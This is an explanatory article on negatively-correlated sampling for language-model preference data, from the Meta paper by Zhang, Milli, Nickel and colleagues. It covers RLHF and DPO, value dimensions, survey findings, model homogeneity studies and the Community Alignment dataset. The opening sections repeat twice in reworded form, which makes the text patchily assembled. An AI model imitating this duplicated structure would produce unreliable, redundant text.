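# Maximilian Nickel and colleagues on negatively-correlated sampling for preference data

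## Preference comparisons and Nickel's part in the work

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to predict text from a very large body of writing, then tune it to answer in ways that people like. Much of this tuning uses preference comparisons, which record that a person, or another model standing in for a person, preferred one response to another for the same prompt. Negatively-correlated (NC) sampling is a way of producing the responses to be compared. Fifteen researchers, nearly all at Meta, proposed it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which also introduced a new dataset. Maximilian Nickel is the last author listed. The researchers argue that the responses people choose between are usually so alike that the comparisons don't capture disagreements over values, and that a model should generate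 the responses together so that they differ.

### From a prompt to a tuned model

Preference data start with a prompt, such as "I'm struggling with a loss," one of the paper's own examples. A model then produces a candidate set, usually two to four responses, and the standard method is temperature sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws a token from those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and at one it uses the model's own probabilities. Each response is generated independently of the others, so if the model strongly favors one kind of response, most of the candidates will be similar.

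When an annotator picks one of the candidate replies, the pick ranks it only against the others shown. Someone who would have liked a reply that spoke to their faith but sees four secular ones still has to choose, and the record then looks like a preference among secular replies. Survey researchers have known for decades that the choice of answer options can change a poll's apparent findings. Zhang and colleagues complain that people who build preference datasets have largely overlooked this.

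The last step is training. The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to people's choices, so that it gives any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

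$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to pick either response, and a lead of one point means that they pick the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, and the two responses must come from the same candidate set. If no set includes both a religious reply and a secular one, the reward model gets no direct evidence of how people weigh the two. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

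Classic RLHF has another well-known problem with disagreement. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the leading methods assume a single set of preferences although users differ. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, at Carnegie Mellon University, describe the outcome as a majority compromise. That problem is about how to aggregate disagreements already in the data. Nickel and his coauthors are concerned with whether the disagreements get into the data at all, and better aggregation would not help with that.

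They used four methods in their training experiments, none of which is classic RLHF. Prompt steering places ten example prompts, each with the response the judge chose, before the new prompt and relies on the model to follow the pattern, without changing its weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses and does not use the rejected ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and his coauthors showed that the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula can be written in terms of the language model itself, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps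 $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO can therefore use the comparisons to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes several responses to one prompt, each response is scored, and training favors those that score above the group's average. In the NC sampling experiments, the score comes from a judge model, GPT-4o, which compares each new response with a candidate from the dataset. Because the experiments don't use a reward model fitted to human choices, their results may not carry over directly to RLHF as companies practice it.

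### The value dimensions and the PRISM dataset

To show that candidate sets hide disagreement, Nickel and colleagues needed a disagreement known to exist. They used the two main axes along which answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, differ. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found these axes, which are called the Inglehart-Welzel (IW) dimensions.

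The first axis runs from traditional values, based on religion and inherited custom, to secular-rational values, based on reason and social change. If a user is struggling with a loss, a chatbot might offer comfort through faith in a traditional reply, or say that healing takes time in a secular one. The second axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. If someone asks whether to leave a dull but steady job, a survival reply would focus on the salary and savings, and a self-expression reply on what the person wants to do with their life.

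The authors acknowledge that two axes can't capture all of human value. They chose these two because they wanted a strong negative result, since a dataset that can't teach a model even the broadest and best-documented differences between people is unlikely to do better with finer ones. I think that reasoning is sound, but success on the IW dimensions would not guarantee success on others.

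## Preference comparisons and Nickel's part in the work

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and then tuned to answer in ways that people like. Much of this tuning uses preference comparisons, which record that a person, or another model standing in for a person, preferred one response to another for the same prompt. Negatively-correlated (NC) sampling is a way of producing the responses to be compared. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which also introduced a new dataset. The paper has fifteen authors, nearly all of them at Meta, and Maximilian Nickel is listed last. They argue that the responses people choose between are usually so alike that the data never capture disagreements over values, and that a model should generate the responses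 together so that they differ.

### From a prompt to a tuned model

Preference data start with a prompt, such as "I'm struggling with a loss," an example Nickel and colleagues use. A model then produces a candidate set, usually two to four responses, typically by temperature sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The software draws a token using those probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and at one it follows the model's own probabilities. Each response is generated without regard to the others, so if the model strongly favors one kind of response, most of the candidate set will be alike.

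An annotator picks one of the candidate responses, which shows only how it compares with the others on offer. Someone who wanted a reply that spoke to their faith but sees four secular ones still has to choose, and the record then looks like a preference among secular replies. Survey researchers have known for decades that the answer options offered can change a poll's apparent findings, and Zhang and colleagues criticize work on preference learning for largely overlooking this.

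The last step is training. The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to people's choices, so that it gives any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

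$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

The reward model predicts which of two responses people will prefer using only the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts that people will pick each response half the time, and if one is a point higher, that they will pick that response about 73 percent of the time. The two responses must come from the same candidate set, so if no set contains both a religious reply and a secular one, the reward model gets no direct evidence of how people weigh the two. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

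Classic RLHF has another well-known problem with disagreement. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the leading methods assume a single set of preferences although users differ. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describe the outcome as a majority compromise. This problem lies in combining disagreements already in the data. NC sampling addresses a different problem, that disagreements may never enter the data, and better ways of combining them would not solve it.

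Zhang and colleagues used four methods in their training experiments, none of them classic RLHF. Prompt steering does not change the model's weights. It places ten example prompts, each with its chosen response, before the new prompt and relies on the model to follow the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses, without using the rejected ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to rewrite the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the language model, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO therefore raises the probability of the chosen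 response relative to the rejected one directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes several responses to one prompt, each response gets a score, and training favors those that score above the group's average. In the NC sampling experiments, a judge model, GPT-4o, scores each new response by comparing it with a candidate from the dataset. The experiments therefore don't use a reward model fitted to human choices, which matters when applying their results to classic RLHF.

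### The value dimensions and the PRISM dataset

To show that candidate sets hide disagreement, the authors needed a disagreement that was known to exist. They used the two main axes of variation that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. These axes are called the Inglehart-Welzel (IW) dimensions.

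The first axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and inherited custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change. If a user is struggling with a loss, a traditional reply might offer comfort through faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The second axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a dull but steady job, a survival reply would focus on salary and savings, and a self-expression reply on what the person wants to do with their life.

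The authors acknowledge that two axes can't capture all of human value. They chose these two because they wanted a strong negative result. If a model can't learn even the broadest and best-documented differences between people from a dataset, it is unlikely to learn finer ones from it. The reasoning is sound, but success on the IW dimensions wouldn't guarantee success on others.

The prompts for the training experiments come from PRISM, which Nickel and colleagues regard as the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in November and December 2023. Participants were asked to discuss their values in some conversations and issues that divide their community in others. In the first turn,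 up to four different models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." In later turns, the participant rated pairs of answers from the model they had rated highest in the first. Kirk and colleagues noticed that these pairs were more alike in style and content than the first-turn answers and received closer ratings.

Zhang and colleagues used only the first turn, which is the more varied part of PRISM and so gives the older way of collecting candidates its best chance of doing well. Their training experiments used PRISM's prompts and candidates, but the GPT-4o judge chose the preferred response in place of the participants' ratings.

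### Who wrote the paper, and when

Lily Hong Zhang and Smitha Milli are equal first authors, and Milli is the corresponding author. The findings are the joint work of all fifteen authors, and the order of names doesn't show who had which idea, though the last author of a machine learning paper is often a senior researcher. Milli submitted the first preprint (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) on 13 July 2025. It had fourteen authors, and the accompanying dataset, Community Alignment, contained "almost 200,000 comparisons". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also appeared at a workshop on human feedback at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the final version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. By then Yasha Sheynin had joined the author list, and the dataset had grown to 233,319 comparisons from 3,603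 annotators.

Nickel received his doctorate from the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich in 2013, while working as a research assistant at Siemens, and was then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. He has been at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, since 2016. His earlier work there was mostly about geometric methods for representing networks and relational knowledge. When he spoke at the University of Chicago in November 2024, his hosts introduced him as a research scientist manager who led FAIR's AI and Society team.

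The February 2026 version of the joint paper lists Nickel at FAIR, which has been one of the four teams of Meta Superintelligence Labs since August 2025, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Meta AI's staff page, *Maximilian Nickel*, still listed him as a research scientist in New York in July 2026, though its text is old. It is less clear whether he still leads the AI and Society team. Nickel calls himself a research scientist who has "also acted" as a manager on his own website.

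### Nickel's 2024 paper on passive data

Before the joint paper, Nickel had worked alone on a related problem. Machine learning researchers usually judge a model by training it on part of their data and measuring its error on the rest. This is safe if the held-back data are a fair random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, asked what happens when researchers instead take whatever data a social system produces, which he calls passive collection. In film ratings, for example, recommendations and popularity have already steered people towards certain films before they rate anything.

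A complete table of true ratings would have a row for each user and a column for each film, but researchers see only a few of its cells. A "possible world" is any complete table consistent with those cells and any other assumptions. Nickel sets a low bar for calling a setting test-valid, requiring only one model whose estimated error is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of its true error with probability at least $1-\delta$ across the possible worlds.

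His proof that many settings fail it needs several assumptions:

- The numbers of ratings per user and per film follow a power law, so that a few have a great many and most have few.
- The model is supposed to do well on every cell of the table equally, including the ones nobody would naturally fill in.
- The true table has rank at most $k$, meaning roughly that $k$ underlying taste factors are enough to reproduce all the ratings.
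- All tables that meet these conditions and fit the data are equally likely.

With $k$ taste factors, each user is described by $k$ unknown numbers, which can't be determined from fewer than $k$ ratings. The exact condition is a little stricter, since the films a user rated must also have enough ratings. Where the condition fails, some unseen cells can vary without limit and still fit the data, and the probability that the error estimate falls within any fixed margin of the truth is zero. This holds for every estimator, including those designed to correct for biased samples.

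The main theorem gives the number of users and films with enough ratings, which falls quickly as the complexity of the world, measured by its rank $k$, increases. Nickel calculated it with parameters that match Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, where the share of users with enough ratings is $(8/k)^{2.38}$. That share is 100 percent at rank 8, 58.8 percent at rank 10, 11.3 percent at rank 20, and 0.2 percent at rank 100. Collecting more data of the same kind helps little, since most new ratings go to films and users that already have plenty. In one worked case with ten million items, reaching a randomly chosen item even once takes at least $2 \times 10^{21}$ samples on average.

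This conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption. We know more about taste than a bound on its rank. For example, ratings stay on a five-star scale, which alone keeps the errors from growing without limit. Nickel replies that using validation to check an assumption it depends on would be circular. That seems right about what researchers can know, but a model may still be doing well even if they can't confirm it.

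His experiment on MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, is easier to interpret. He fitted 100 different tables of rank 50, all of which matched the known ratings almost exactly. On half of the unseen ratings, two tables differed by 23 to 49 percent of the full range, depending on the pair. For a model of rank 60, validation would also vary by occupation, holding for 67 percent of the users listed as technicians but only 14 percent of those listed as homemakers.

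This resembles the argument for NC sampling, although the comparison is an inference that Nickel does not draw himself. In both cases, a machine narrows the options before people express a preference, and researchers then treat the result as a record of what people want. More data from the same source would help little in either case. Nickel proposed aiming new data collection at the gaps and letting the people concerned help curate the data. A candidate set built to cover neglected values could be seen as a step of the first kind. Nickel thanks Milli, among others, for comments.

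The two papers differ greatly, though. The 2024 paper is about whether anyone can check a model, while the joint paper is about whether a model can learn certain preferences at all. The annotators for Community Alignment were hired for the job, so the data are not passive in Nickel's sense. His theorem also doesn't cover language models that give similar answers, so the case for NC sampling rests on the joint paper's experiments. Nickel appears to have made no separate public statement about the method, so the joint paper is the only guide to his view of it.

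## How similar candidate responses hide disagreement

Zhang and colleagues open with the grieving user because a developer might have to serve both people who want a spiritual reply and people who want a secular one. A simple formula shows how much information is lost when all the candidates are secular. It is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. Let $x$ be how spiritual a reply is, from 0 to 1, and let $\beta$ be a person's taste for spirituality, which is negative if they dislike it. The probability that the person prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

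$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(\beta(x_a - x_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta x$ as each reply's score. Take one person with $\beta = 2$ and another with $\beta = -2$:

| Candidate pair | $x_a - x_b$ | First person picks $a$ | Second person picks $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spiritual reply, one secular | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| One reply slightly more spiritual | 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
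| Two equally secular replies | 0 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the two people have opposite tastes but leave identical records. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the formula multiplies $\beta$ by zero. In the middle row, each comparison gives only a little information about taste, so estimating either person's taste to a given precision takes about 42 times as many comparisons as in the first row.

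Real secular replies differ in length, tone and detail, so people will choose between them on those grounds, and a model can learn those preferences but nothing about spirituality. Besides varied candidates, researchers need to know which annotator made each choice. If half the annotators have $\beta = 2$ and half have $\beta = -2$, the spiritual reply wins half of the pooled comparisons, which looks like indifference. PRISM and Community Alignment both record who made each choice.

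### What people chose in five countries

The formula matters only if people want different things from a chatbot. Nickel and his coauthors first ran a small exploratory study on Remesh, a platform where participants write their own responses and vote on other people's. They considered four value dimensions, including views on gender roles, and the two IW dimensions stood out as separating people's preferences.

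For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom," and each participant saw a random 20 of them.

For each prompt, participants picked one of four short responses written by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers got one of these, the default response, by asking only for a short answer. They selected the other three by hand from responses written to express different values, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. About 70 percent of the prompts used an Inglehart-Welzel dimension. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival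 choice as 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of these values.

Most people scored near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The countries looked much alike, which is a little surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain much of the variation between cultures in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect the countries looked similar because the prompts were about things like writing help and travel tips, while the World Values Survey includes questions about God and abortion. If they are right, a separate model for each country would do little to address this kind of disagreement, because it lies within countries.

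The spread of individual scores needs caution, though, because each score may rest on few choices. A participant saw about 14 IW prompts on average, and the main analysis drops every prompt on which they chose the default response. Americans chose the default 61 percent of the time. If the rate was similar on the IW prompts, an American's two scores together rest on five or six choices. Someone picking at random among the three curated responses would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so chance alone would scatter people widely. The survey is good evidence that people choose different responses to the same prompt, but weaker evidence that each person has stable values a model could learn.

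### What 21 models wrote, and the 41 percent figure

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 commercial and open models, including Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and sampled 20 responses per prompt at a temperature of one. GPT-4o compared each response with the balanced one from the survey and scored it on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that different models give much the same responses.

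The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity. In Hindi, it stressed free access, accuracy and saving time.

The judge's labels matched the researchers' on 80 to 91 percent of the survey's curated responses, depending on the language and dimension. But those responses were two or three sentences long and meant to express a value clearly, so the judge may do worse on ordinary chatbot answers. The scoring also pushes the models' scores towards the extremes. The judge records a tie only when it is exactly equally confident in both answers, so a reply that is barely more secular than the balanced one still scores 1, while a person who picks the balanced reply scores 0.5. The direction of the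 models' lean is probably right, but the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

The researchers also tried lower temperatures (0 and 0.5 according to the main text, 0 and 0.1 according to the appendix) and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, based on tests of 14 models. At each step, a model gives most of the probability to a few good tokens and ranks many other good ones far lower, among tokens that lead to nonsense. Raising the temperature makes the nonsense more likely along with the good alternatives.

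Developers can cut off unlikely tokens, but this also removes good alternatives, and the losses compound. If a cutoff kept 90 percent of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12 percent of the good responses would still be reachable. Newer models have the same problem. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether responses made sense, not which values they expressed, so applying their explanation to spiritual and secular replies is an inference.

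Nickel and colleagues found that the models' English responses align with only 41 percent of human preferences. They calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at or above both. The other 59 percent were more traditional, or more survival-oriented, than any of the models.

Nobody in the survey rated the 21 models' responses, so the 41 percent figure doesn't measure how many people the models satisfy. Someone with a balanced score might be happy with a mildly secular reply, and someone inside the 41 percent might want a spiritual one when grieving. The figure also depends heavily on outliers. Adding one unusually traditional and survival-oriented model would raise it, even if the other 21 stayed the same.

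An average is also a poor measure of range. A model that wrote traditional replies half the time and secular ones the other half would score the same as a model that always wrote balanced replies, but only the first would give annotators a real choice. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate three goals that researchers often confuse: covering the range of views people hold, following a perspective on request, and matching how common each view is. The 41 percent figure doesn't directly measure any of them. The argument about candidate sets depends more on how often a set of four included a traditional or survival response at all, and most sets did not include one.

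### The default responses people preferred

The best evidence against Nickel and colleagues' view that models' default responses suit few people comes from their own survey. People chose the default response 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Random picking among four responses would give 25 percent. Americans picked the default more often than the three alternatives combined, which would be odd if it suited so few people.

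Zhang and colleagues leave these choices out of their main analysis because the default response was usually secular-rational or self-expression-oriented, so participants often had two responses from one end of a dimension and only one from the other. This concern is reasonable because, with two responses worth 1, one worth 0.5 and one worth 0, people choosing at random would average 0.625 instead of 0.5 and would appear to lean secular.

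Nickel and colleagues also report the results with the default choices included. Scores then shift towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country still falls on the survival side, and the traditional versus secular-rational dimension stays balanced. So the finding that people differ does not depend on excluding the default choices.

The distance between people and models does depend on whether the default choices are dropped, at least on the self-expression dimension. Dropping them removes the cases in which a model's usual answer won, so the main analysis makes people look further from the models than they are. But people who picked the default response didn't necessarily endorse its values. It was the only one of the four written simply to answer the question, and someone who wants to know who the Normans were may just prefer an answer that wasn't written to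 express a worldview.

On balance, the default choices badly weaken any claim that models fail most people, at least on everyday prompts, but they weaken the claim about candidate sets much less. Even in the United States, people preferred one of the other responses 39 percent of the time, and in India 65 percent. Some of the responses they preferred were also secular or balanced, but others were of a kind that ordinary candidate sets often lack.

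The difference between the United States and India is also striking because the countries looked so similar on the IW dimensions. The survey can't show whether it comes from different tastes, from the translations (half of the Indian participants read the responses in Hindi), or from less careful answering, which would pull the rate towards 25 percent.

### Whether newer models still answer alike

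The 21 models date from 2024 and early 2025, which is old for this field. The best-known later evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses per model to each request. It measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity near 1 means that two texts are very close. The average similarity among a single model's responses to a request was above 0.8 for 79 percent of the model and request combinations. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

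Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. An even split could reflect opposing values or indifference, because two identical replies split everyone 50/50 in the formula above. The disagreement therefore doesn't establish that similar candidates can capture opposing values.

The main critique comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. *Artificial Hivemind* uses the similarity of randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2, as its reference point, but those pairs are dissimilar because they mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer and his coauthors instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. They found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. A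 good part of the apparent sameness therefore comes from texts answering the same question. Some effect remains, because the original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its random pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected responses from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average similarity between responses from the same model was still 0.805. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5 percent of responses. This example makes the hivemind argument look stronger than it should, because time was among the least varied of the study's twelve topics and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive here.

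In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared model responses with human ones on other requests. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each answered by several volunteers, and collected responses from 23 open-weight models. Average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every response to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between the same-model and human averages. Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for different models, so that comparison is a little less certain.

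Whether models are becoming more alike depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures of content and style. The distance between different models fell 10 percent when measured with embeddings, but rose 9.6 percent when responses were matched sentence by sentence, a method that tracked people's judgments of meaning better. The distance clearly changed on 21 of the measures, and it grew on 14 of those.

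Meanwhile, each model's own responses became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. For preference data, this may matter more than the comparison between models, because developers often draw a whole candidate set from one model. Switching to a newer model would then tend to make the candidates more alike, while mixing several models might add more variety than it used to.

But none of these later studies scores responses on the IW dimensions. Qiu and colleagues would count two replies to the grieving user as quite different if they had few words in common and different layouts, even if both were secular. The later work makes it likely that newer models still produce candidates that are too similar in general, but the evidence that candidates lean towards particular values still comes from the 21 older models.

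## How negatively-correlated sampling works

With temperature sampling, the second response to a prompt is just as likely to be secular whether or not the first one was. In NC sampling, as Zhang and colleagues define it, once a candidate set includes one type of response, similar responses become less likely to be included. If the grieving user's set already has a reply about healing taking time, the next reply should be less likely to make the same point. The definition doesn't specify how a developer produces this effect or how strong it must be.

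### The determinantal model

Nickel and his coauthors cite the determinantal point process (DPP) as the formal model, which is a probability distribution over subsets of a collection. A common analogy is positively charged particles in a narrow box, where a particle at one spot makes another nearby unlikely.

A symmetric matrix $K$, with a row and a column for each item, describes the whole process. In the standard definition, which *Markov Properties of Discrete Determinantal Point Processes* (2018) sets out, the probability that the chosen subset contains every item in some group is the determinant of that group's part of $K$. For a single item $i$ this is $K_{ii}$, the probability of choosing $i$ at all. For two items it is

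$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both chosen}) = K_{ii}K_{jj} - K_{ij}^2$$

The first term is the probability of choosing both items if the choices were independent. The second term subtracts the square of $K_{ij}$, so it can only lower that probability. $K_{ij}$ is larger in magnitude for more similar items, so the reduction is larger for them.

Suppose the process includes each of two secular replies half the time. If they were chosen independently, both would appear in the set 25 percent of the time. With $K_{ij} = 0.4$, this falls to 9 percent. A spiritual reply that is also included half the time, but has $K_{ij} = 0.1$ with both secular replies, would appear with each of them 24 percent of the time.

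However strong the repulsion, $K_{ii}$ stays the same. A DPP can therefore change which responses appear together without changing how often each one appears.

### One prompt, four responses

Instead of building such a matrix, Zhang and colleagues ask a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to put a marker at the start of each. The prompt doesn't mention religion, security or any other particular value.

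This can work because a language model conditions each token on everything already in its context. If $c$ is the user's message plus the instruction, the probability of the whole set is

$$p(y_1 \mid c)\; p(y_2 \mid c, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid c, y_1, y_2)\; p(y_4 \mid c, y_1, y_2, y_3)$$

With temperature sampling, every factor would be $p(y_i \mid x)$, where $x$ is the user's message alone. In the single pass, the model conditions on its first three responses when it generates the fourth, and a model that follows the instruction will put less probability on repeating them. Nothing enforces this, so the negative correlation depends on how well the model follows the instruction.

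The paper's appendix shows six models' replies to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" With temperature sampling, all four of GPT-4o's replies opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With negatively-correlated sampling, its replies gave different advice: take a break, talk through the task, try five minutes of work first, or accept that life isn't all about productivity. An annotator who admires hard work can now choose a different reply from one who thinks people need more rest.

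The order of the replies fits the formula. Each model's first NC reply looks much like its usual ones, because there were no earlier replies to avoid. In five of the six models, the second reply steers the user back towards the task. Qwen2.5-72B instead welcomes the chat in all four replies, so the instruction had little effect on it.

None of the six models' responses mentioned religion or family. Zhang and colleagues take examples like this as some assurance that NC sampling reaches values outside the IW dimensions. That seems fair, but it also means the disagreement came from the model, and it was mild.

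### How much coverage improves

The researchers measured coverage on the everyday prompts from their survey, using sets of four. The first two columns of figures below are their averages across models. The last two are rough estimates calculated from those averages, treating all prompts and models as alike.

| Value | Coverage, temperature sampling | Coverage, NC sampling | Implied rate per independent draw | Independent draws needed to match NC |
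|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% | 4% | 23 |
| Survival | 30% | 53% | 8.5% | 9 |

If each draw has probability $p$ of being traditional, four draws include at least one traditional response with probability $1-(1-p)^4$. Setting this to 0.15 gives $p \approx 0.04$, and at that rate it takes about 23 draws to reach 60 percent. The actual number of draws is probably higher, because some prompts will hardly ever produce a traditional reply. NC sampling therefore greatly reduces the number of replies needed, which matters because no annotator will read 23 replies to one message. Even so, 40 percent of the NC sets had no traditional response and 47 percent had no survival response.

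Coverage also rises if a rare value becomes more common, so these figures don't show that the responses are negatively correlated. A model that wrote each response independently, with about a 20 percent chance of making it traditional, would reach 60 percent coverage.

On the same rough assumptions, repulsion at fixed rates can't be the main cause of the gain. If 4 percent of responses are traditional, then at most 16 percent of four-response sets can contain one, even if no set contains two. For 60 percent of sets to contain one, at least 15 percent of all responses must be traditional. The prompt must therefore have made traditional replies much more common overall, which a DPP with a fixed $K_{ii}$ would not do. Repulsion could account for more of the gain if the temperature-sampled traditional replies were concentrated on a few prompts.

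The cause matters mainly to people trying to improve the method, since a set with both kinds of reply is useful to an annotator either way. Perhaps a developer could do as well with four separate calls, each asking for a different value. None of the three datasets in the training experiments was built that way, so the experiments don't measure the benefit of writing the responses together.

### The method in use: Community Alignment

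Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all the candidates in the Community Alignment dataset. In the first turn of each conversation, it generated three negatively-correlated (NC) responses in one pass, plus a default response with only the instruction to be short but complete. In later turns, all four were NC responses. The prompt was more carefully written than the one in the experiments, with instructions not to open with phrases like "From Y perspective" and to make each response stand on its own.

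Including the default response lets researchers see how often people prefer the model's usual answer. As in the survey, though, people may pick it for reasons other than the values it expresses.

Conversations lasted two to four turns. Annotators began with prompts the researchers supplied and then used their own. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree over the same candidates. PRISM doesn't allow this because it has one annotator per prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which should make it easier to estimate one person's tastes. Two thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of comparisons.

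The researchers also used Llama to draft the shared prompts, and told it to avoid politics, human rights and health, among other topics. Disagreement is therefore easiest to measure on fairly tame subjects. The instructions for annotators' own prompts, however, invited them to bring up religion, politics and family.

The 3,603 annotators are not a representative sample of their countries. They came through a data labeling company and had to know some English, even if they annotated in Hindi or Italian. In India 69 percent were men, and in the United States 42 percent had started or finished a graduate degree. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Zhang and colleagues also provide subsets, 2,215 people in all, that are roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They had hoped to balance education too but could not.

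### Other ways to get varied candidates

Other researchers have compared ways of asking a model for several answers, mostly without studying values. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared independent draws with enumeration and iteration on school mathematics problems. In enumeration, the model lists several solutions in one pass, much as in NC sampling. In iteration, each new call shows the model its earlier solutions and asks for another.

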